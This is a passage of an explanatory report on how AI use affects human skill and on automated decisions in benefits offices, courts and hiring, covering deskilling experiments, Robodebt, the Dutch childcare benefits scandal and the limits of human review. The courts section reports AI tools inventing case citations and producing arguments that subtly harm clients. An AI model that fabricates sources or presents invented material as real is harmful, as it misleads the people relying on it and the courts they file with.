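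How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results of the people without AI.

But people in these groups chose whether and how to use the chatbot. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had a chatbot. Neither group had practised with AI, so AI cannot explain the difference. People who ignore an available chatbot are probably already more able or more determined, even though the short test at the start found no significant difference. People who ask for answers may be less able or less determined, which would account for some of their low score.

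Liu and colleagues assigned participants at random, so their results show that 10 to 15 minutes with an answer-giving chatbot lowered performance immediately afterwards. The results do not show that anyone's ability declined. People without AI had just done about a dozen problems unaided, while many of the others reached the final three problems with little practice and perhaps some annoyance at losing the chatbot. The researchers did not test anyone hours or days later, and they say the effect might either build up or wear off with daily use.

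### Answers, hints and tutors

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a longer experiment in real classrooms. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics without AI, with an unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, or with an AI tutor that guided them through a problem. Practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

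The tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did much better in practice without doing measurably better in the exam. A school that judged either product by homework marks would have concluded that it worked very well. The experiment tested only one subject and an early model, GPT-4, so the 17% figure may not apply to other courses or newer tools.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people had to spend to get help. They asked 124 people to arrange six objects in the right order using a set of logical clues. In the middle part of the session, some had no help, while others could spend a small or a larger number of points to see where one object belonged. Everyone worked without help in the first and last parts, and everyone improved between them. Speed rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute for people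 with no access to help in the middle part, 1.66 for those whose help took more points and 1.32 for those whose help took fewer. These differences were statistically weak. The groups' final accuracy was practically the same, but the people whose help took fewer points were slower.

People improved more when a larger share of their time on a puzzle came before their first request for help. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for that and for initial ability, the number of requests made no clear difference. The finding fits the classroom result, since a hint leaves some of the work to the learner. But it is a correlation, and people who try for longer before asking may simply be more eager to learn.

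*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports that, across several fields, later declines in skill were concentrated among people who had received complete solutions, while those who got partial answers or hints declined less. The paper also cites evidence that AI does more harm when it is available before people have tried to understand the task. A student who reads the solution before trying the problem has no attempt to compare it with, and so misses the chance to see where their own reasoning fails.

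### Learning on the job

Employers often count on junior staff to learn while they work. Shen and Tamkin, in a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete program. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

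The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, but all 26 of them finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The widest gap was in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided.

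Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of working | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
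| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored nearly as well on the quiz as those without AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants again chose their own methods. Random assignment supports the overall gap in quiz scores, but it does not show that programmers could close the gap by changing how they use AI. Participants were also told to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and they took the quiz right afterward. An employee who expects to use the same code for a year has more reason to learn it than they did.

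Other learners have done well with AI. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who had a code-writing tool with beginners who did not. While the first group had the tool, their programs were 1.8 times as likely to be correct. They did about as well as the others once it was gone and scored slightly higher a week later, although that later difference was not statistically significant.

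Some workers seem to keep what AI has taught them. Tsipursky reports on a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept part of the improvement. Outages are not a controlled test, and the study covered only one firm. Still, the agents had seen many good replies and could watch how customers reacted, feedback that a student copying an answer does not get.

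### Experienced specialists

The people in these experiments were mostly learning or practising. The best-known evidence that experts can lose an established skill comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher detection rate lowers patients' risk of bowel cancer and death.

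*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

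According to The Hospitalist, the later procedures were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so doctors could not save the tool for their hardest patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the tool's introduction, and according to the review, the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend might explain the fall. The rate also fell further in centres where it had started higher. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a rate that was unusually high by luck would tend to drop anyway.

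Even a real fall in the detection rate might not mean that doctors have lost skill. The researchers themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Inattention and lost skill would both lower the detection rate, but a doctor who pays less attention on days without the tool could recover quickly, whereas one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma would need retraining.

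Other evidence is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" for using AI in colonoscopy. A later trial report, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, still describes evidence on either effect as scarce. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided detection rates, but it is not enough to establish that AI makes doctors worse.

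A study of cancer specialists shows in more detail how skills might fade. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 people at a North American hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff work and asked them to think aloud. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after some months, a senior doctor told them, "My intuition is rusting." One specialist who used to draw up three or four alternative plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version.

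By the ninth month, at least three of the planners said they had become slower at making plans by hand. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of them to make one without AI. They did, but took longer than they used to. This was an informal exercise with no comparison group, and nearly everything else in the study is what staff said about themselves. Some of them feared that AI would reduce them to "button-pushers", which could make them quicker to notice a decline or to suspect one. The study shows how a loss of skill might feel to the people experiencing it, but does not measure how large the loss was. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) goes further when it cites the study as finding a gradual erosion of expertise.

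Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Surveys, brain activity and practice records

In a widely discussed 2025 survey by Gerlich, people who used AI more often scored lower on measures of critical thinking. Frequent use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike difficult thinking may also use AI more, so the survey provides little evidence about lasting skill.

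Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without ChatGPT, and described the result as an accumulation of "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues count this study among those limited by small samples. One would also expect lower brain activity in people who are doing less of a task, and that alone does not show that they will be worse at it later.

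Records of what people do over several years are more useful, though they have the same difficulty showing cause and effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two leading international competitions. The paper suggests that contests which ban AI filter out people who use it to replace practice rather than supplement it.

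Employers and AI companies mostly collect usage records. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, these records show people applying skills they already have, but seldom show whether newcomers are gaining any. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but so far only in small settings and mostly over short periods.

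### Calculators, writing and satnavs

People have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years without becoming generally less capable. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, note that writing reduced how much people had to remember, and later tools reduced how much they had to calculate. People often responded by specialising in other mental work. On this view, a person who solves fewer fractions after using a chatbot has lost little of value and can spend the time saved on harder problems.

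Gutoreva and colleagues accept the history of earlier tools but doubt that it applies to generative AI, which also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. A calculator leaves its user to decide what to calculate and what the result means. The difference is real, but people have long left such judgments to doctors, lawyers and accountants. Most people cannot check their accountant's work, so they rely on training and professional rules to keep accountants competent, which only works if some people still learn accounting.

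Some simple skills are needed to learn harder ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that someone who never understood them will struggle with algebra. An engineer who forgets long division loses very little, but a ten-year-old who never learns what division means may lose the chance to become an engineer. The calculator is therefore a less reassuring precedent for beginners than for people who already understand the work.

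Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way, and most drivers accept that in exchange for fewer wrong turns. What people do with the time they save also matters. A benefits officer who saves an hour on a file could use it to phone the claimant and ask about gaps in the file, which would exercise a different and possibly more valuable skill. The officer gets no such practice if the agency assigns four more files instead.

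### Which skills still matter

Testing people without AI overstates the harm to those who will always have it. The relevant measure for them is how well they work with AI, and in the experiments above people usually did better while they had it. The harm from lost skill depends partly on how often people have to work without AI.

Suppose a colonoscopy tool raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, but the rate falls by 6 points when doctors who are used to the tool work without it. The 6 comes from the Polish study, and the 8 is invented. A hospital that uses the tool in 95% of procedures gains 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 6 = 7.3 points overall, while one that uses it in 20% loses 3.2 points. The break-even point is about 43%. Even when a hospital's average rises, the detection rate is still 6 points lower for patients examined without the tool.

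People need skill to supervise an AI even if it never goes down. Shen and Tamkin argue that a programmer who oversees AI-written code needs to understand the underlying concepts, read code and diagnose errors, while remembering the exact wording of commands matters less. The AI users they studied fell furthest behind in debugging, which is one of the skills needed for oversight. A benefits officer would similarly need to know the rules, spot a date that does not fit and suspect that a letter is missing, but can safely leave typing up the decision to the AI.

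Denton and colleagues at Google make the same point about professional work generally. Heavy AI use may weaken the expertise people need to write good instructions and catch bad output. Some of the cancer specialists still had that expertise. One told Ehsan and colleagues that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of radiation dose limits that the AI had missed.

It is uncertain how long people will be skilled enough to supervise AI. If a system becomes much better than its supervisors, those who only maintain today's skills will not be able to follow its reasoning, which is the "impossible task" Bainbridge described. They may still be able to check its results, because checking is often easier than doing. A programmer can run a program they could not have written, and an officer can compare one date in a summary with one pay slip. The skills worth protecting may therefore shift from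 producing answers to designing and carrying out checks.

### Keeping skills in practice

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. Similarly, one of the cancer specialists made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly contest to predict what the AI would propose. Staff who later tried out a set of safeguards with Ehsan and colleagues proposed monthly drills without AI and a list of tasks to keep in human hands. When a colleague asked for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied that it would be hard to win support for this when they were 15% faster with AI.

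Keeping up the skill need not take much time. If a benefits file takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes with an AI summary, 100 files take 100 hours by hand or 25 with summaries. An officer who decided 5 of the 100 by hand would need 28.75 hours, which keeps most of the time saved. The harder objection is that claimants and patients should not be harmed so that staff can practice. An officer could avoid this by deciding from the full file before opening the AI summary. Doing so can already help the officer catch the tool's errors, and it would also provide safe practice and feedback. Similarly, a doctor could assess a recorded colonoscopy before seeing the AI's findings.

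New employees need more than an occasional drill, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. An agency could have them decide cases from the complete files for their first months and introduce AI summaries once they pass a test without AI. It would have to supervise that test. In early trials of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions.

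The same temptation limits what better tutor design can do, because a student whose school provides a hints-only tutor can open another chatbot and ask for the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore call fixes aimed at users "band-aids" and want developers to build general assistants that take people's long-term abilities into account. An assistant that withholds answers would irritate people who don't want to learn the task, so it would need a way to detect who does.

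Software can also prompt people to think about how they are working. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback led people to hand less work over to an AI assistant. That should preserve some practice, but only a later test without the assistant can show whether they have kept the skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish colonoscopy study, told Lenharo in 2026 that there was still "no established solution against deskilling".

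## Automated decisions in public offices, courts and companies

An officer who can still read a full file well may not have time to. The agency decides how many files each officer handles, what appears on the screen, what the refusal letter explains and who hears the appeal. A US federal inventory from April 2026 listed 3,611 government uses of AI, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Many of these uses do not involve decisions about people, so the inventory does not show how many decisions agencies have automated.

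### One claim from data to appeal

Suppose a benefits agency adds a tool that looks for fraud. The tool combines a claimant's form with tax and payroll records and produces a score. If the score is high, an official reviews the claim and clears or refuses it. The agency then sends a notice, and the claimant may appeal.

An error can enter an automated decision early, for example when payroll records list one employer under two spellings and the software counts the same wages twice. A later step catches the mistake only if someone checks other evidence, such as the pay slips. If the claimant's letter gives a total without the calculation, the claimant can't tell which number to dispute. Even a successful appeal may correct only that claim, without changing how the software matches payroll records.

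Review matters most when fraud is rare. Imagine 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and a tool that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. The reviewer confirms 95% of flags, whether or not they are right:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 855 | about 4,700 | about 5,560 |

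Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 85% of the people the tool flags are honest, even though the tool sounds accurate. A much better reviewer, who clears 80% of the flagged honest claims and confirms 90% of the flagged fraudulent ones, would still refuse 990 honest people and 810 fraudsters.

The agency would learn little of this from appeals. If one in ten of the 4,700 wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the agency records 470 mistakes in 100,000 claims and has no record of the other 4,230, so it may reasonably think it is doing well.

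### How review becomes approval by habit

A reviewer with 1,500 working hours a year and 5,850 flags to check has about 15 minutes for each. If reading a full file takes an hour, the reviewer can do so for only about a quarter of the flags. Automation bias will sway some of the remaining decisions in favour of the flag, but even a reviewer without that bias would have to approve most flags on trust.

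Blame can have the same effect. In the example, a flagged claim is 5.5 times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. If the agency punishes a missed fraud more than 5.5 times as severely as a wrongful refusal, a reviewer who wants only to avoid punishment will still confirm every flag. Such a difference in punishment is plausible because a missed fraud may reach the newspapers, while the reviewer never hears about most wrongful refusals.

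Reviewers also need reasons they can test. An official can investigate "the declared hours exceed the nursery's opening hours" but not "this claim scored 0.91". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a Dutch risk model that sent childcare benefit claims to officials for review without showing why each claim had been selected. The report calls the model a "black box", meaning a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal workings they can't.

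Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe how such arrangements might leave officials with the formal authority to decide while practical control moves to whoever prepares the information they see. Niu also claims that AI support can make failures less visible to the public even if it doesn't make them less common. The argument is theoretical, but we can compare it with two well-documented scandals.

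### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited as a warning about AI, used simple income averaging rather than machine learning. The law based each fortnight's benefit on what a person had earned in that fortnight, but employers reported pay to the tax office for a whole year or some other period of employment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided the reported pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. The software then asked the person to explain any difference. If they couldn't, the Department of Human Services demanded money back.

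Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other 13. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and every dollar of earnings above $200 reduces it by 50 cents. The person earns nothing while on benefits, so $500 is the right amount and there is no debt. But the tax record shows only a total of $26,000:

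$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000 \text{ dollars a fortnight}$$

Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would lose 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 of the benefit. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $5,200. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which brings the total to $5,720.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but very few of those affected had it. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy how many recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year: fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on unemployment or student payments, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments.

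The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year, officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. The new scheme shifted that work to recipients, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Some had to find pay slips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months.

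Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many of the others had moved house or didn't understand that they had to reply, and the software used averaging when they didn't. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The flaw was easy to see. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. By the start of 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, yet the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme met legal requirements, and ministers cited this conclusion for years. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly set aside debts calculated by averaging. The department corrected those cases and carried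 on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

Two recipients took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. One of them, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for half the tax year and studied on benefits for the other half, almost exactly as in the example above. The government's chief legal adviser concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and on 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop relying on it. The announcement came more than four years after the first pilots and nearly three years after the press reports.

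The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this money.

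Part of the delay came from concealment, which a better calculation alone would not have prevented. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Australia is still correcting another error in how it assigned earnings to benefit periods. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that in 2021 the tribunal found problems with how Services Australia, the department's successor, had applied a rule in force from 2003 to 2020. The Federal Court settled part of the dispute in the government's favour in July 2025. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*, the agency will recalculate affected debts using pay slips that show daily income, where it can get them, whereas Robodebt was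 designed to work without such evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning risk model to select applications for officials to check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. At least from March 2016 to October 2018, it took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later found this discriminatory. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful data processing.

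The parents' largest losses came from a rule that people chose. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare bill, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme* gives the example of a parent who had to repay a year's benefit because one month's receipt was missing. Under this "all or nothing" rule, a parent who received €12,000 and still owed the nursery €200 would have owed the authority the full €12,000. If officials also judged that the parent had been grossly negligent, they could refuse a repayment plan suited to the parent's income and demand €500 a month for two years.

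*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, found that the law did not explicitly require the tax authority to cancel the benefit. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce it instead. Officials chose the strict reading, which the lawyer had called merely "arguable", and the highest administrative court upheld it. After that, ministers and officials cited the court when anyone asked for leniency.

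Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a nursery or childminding agency under suspicion, before checking the parents individually. They spoke of an "80/20" approach, meaning that 80% of the group would be in the wrong, but had no data to support the figure. The authority had received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the money each year by cutting incorrect payments. Parents could object, but the process was slow, and the people who reviewed objections were not independent of the first assessor.

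In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families in one of these group investigations. Ministers treated it as an isolated case. The government abandoned the rule in October 2019, about ten years after officials adopted it, and only after further court rulings, pressure from parliament and an advisory committee. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same could happen again.

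The damage was severe, though its extent is disputed. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, although it is unclear from that number alone how many would otherwise have stayed at home. The state has compensated 44,000 people. But according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. They said the junior ministers in charge had stopped officials from using records that would have shown this, and that politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without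 reassessing every file.

The risk model influenced whom officials checked, and it probably exposed some groups to the rule more than others. But the rule would still have ruined people even if a flawless model had flagged only parents with missing receipts. Replacing the software with human inspectors would not have helped much either, because the group investigations already relied on inspectors.

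### Job applicants

Private companies leave fewer public records of their automated decisions than public offices do, so lawsuits are one of the few ways to learn about them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. Workday denies the claims, and the ruling did not decide whether its software discriminates.

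The case shows how little a rejected applicant can find out. A claimant who loses benefits knows the amount and can usually appeal, but a job applicant receives a polite refusal and can't tell whether a person read the application. One refusal proves nothing, because most applicants for any job are rejected. Someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to detect a pattern, and the companies hold that data.

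### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced an unusually good public record of unchecked AI output. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026) reports that the count had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

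These errors surface because other people look up the citations. The opposing side has a strong reason to check whether a precedent exists and can do so in seconds with a legal database, and the judge may check as well. A lawyer who files a fake case therefore risks being caught. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

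The database doesn't measure how common the problem is. Charlotin explains that it covers decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, not every filing that contains a fake citation, and that it includes a few cases where AI use was only alleged. A tripling in under ten months could reflect more careless filings, more filings by AI users or more vigilant judges. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer. Some of them might have filed nothing without AI, so the count doesn't show that AI has made court filings worse overall.

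Specialist legal tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that measured error rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that search legal documents before they answer. Newer tools may make fewer errors.

Other AI errors are harder to check. Hicks points out that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which an opponent has no reason to complain about. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 court cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge "weep when reading". A database search could not have revealed that the statement's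 emotion came from a prompt. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

### Whether human review corrects automated decisions

Governments often answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies of this kind. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of review makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and blame the reviewer afterwards. Green doesn't propose removing people, but wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that their form of review works before the public and its representatives approve its use.

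In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial and who can overrule an algorithm's risk score. When overruling the score, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Human review can therefore improve decisions, but an agency can't assume that its own reviewers will outperform the algorithm.

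The best counter-evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score from a machine-learning system. For a time, a technical fault made the system display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they couldn't see the correct one. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9%.

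These workers had spoken to the caller, so they had information that the algorithm lacked, and they could act on it. An official who receives only a score and the records that produced it is in a weaker position. This suggests that human reviewers help when they have independent evidence, enough time and permission to disagree. The Allegheny findings also fit Green's demand for evidence, since they come from measuring one particular kind of review.

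The tendency to defer to algorithms isn't universal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert and found no sign that they were more likely to follow the algorithm. However, the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually suspicious of algorithms.

Officials who decide without algorithms also make mistakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) estimates from New York City records that an algorithm choosing whom to release before trial could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures come from simulations, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The Dutch inquiry also describes serious failures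 of human judgment. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans on grounds of malice or gross negligence, in many cases without a second assessor. A common reason was that a parent had been late in reporting the end of childcare.

To find out which is better, an agency can have officials use the full files to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's results, then have a separate panel investigate the claims on which the officials and the tool disagree. The sample should include claims the tool didn't flag. In the invented example, these include all 100 frauds the tool missed, so reviewing only the flagged files would find none of them.

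### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

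Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a brief approval by an official were enough to escape it, the reviewer who confirms 95% of flags would be enough. The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Lawyers for the Dutch government have since judged that automated selection of people for fraud checks probably falls under Article 22 too, though they stressed that the courts have not settled the matter.

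Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI for "high-risk" uses, which include decisions on public benefits and hiring, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

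The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring.

Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a system, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or specify how often reviewers should disagree. An agency could satisfy much of it with good software and still give staff 15 minutes a file. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. An averaging calculator like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it. Article 22 would offer better protection in that case because it applies to automated decisions however simple the arithmetic.

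### Congestion and decisions nobody can examine

Laws about single decisions may not address the effects of AI changing the number of decisions and disputes. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways AI could weaken institutions even if every individual output is acceptable. Two of them directly concern public offices.

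The first is "congested bureaucracy". Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule takes effort, which has kept submissions few enough for staff to read. AI removes most of that effort. Each person gains by submitting more, but officials' attention is limited, so everyone waits longer. Agencies may respond with fees, complicated forms or automatic filters, which people with money and time can get past most easily. Detecting AI text doesn't solve the problem, since a genuine claimant may have used AI to write a valid appeal.

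The paper's example of an overwhelmed office did not involve AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests that election staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to spend substantial time answering them. Courts offer more direct evidence, since judges complained to Bloomberg Government that fake citations distract from the merits of cases. But people who worry about congestion can underrate the benefit of easier appeals. In the invented example, 4,230 wrongly refused people never appealed. If AI helped half of them appeal, the agency would face 2,115 more appeals, all justified.

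Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the other problem "unauditable authority", meaning power that nobody can properly examine. They accept that human officials can be opaque too, but argue that three features of AI combine to defeat oversight. An AI system's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, and investigators can't cross-examine it as they would a witness. It can make millions of decisions, while courts and auditors work at human speed. And trade secrets or contracts may keep outsiders from inspecting it.

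Robodebt supports the second and third points better than the first. Anyone with a calculator could have reproduced its debts, but the notices sent to recipients did not explain the calculation, and tribunal rulings against the scheme stayed unpublished. However, the royal commission was able to establish who had known what, because it could question 115 witnesses and obtain more than 958,000 documents. If a model had selected the method and nobody had recorded why, the commission would have had less evidence. Cofone argues that using AI does not free an agency from its duty to defend the reasons for a decision, though it can make that duty harder to meet.

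Some safeguards don't depend on understanding the model. An agency can keep the data behind each decision, print the calculation in the notice, publish appeal rulings and suspend a rule when several appeals overturn its decisions for the same reason. The benefits claimant whose pay slips predate an illness would get more use from a letter that reads "we assumed you work 20 hours a week, based on a pay slip from March" than from an account of how the summary tool works.

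## False information from AI assistants and fabricated media

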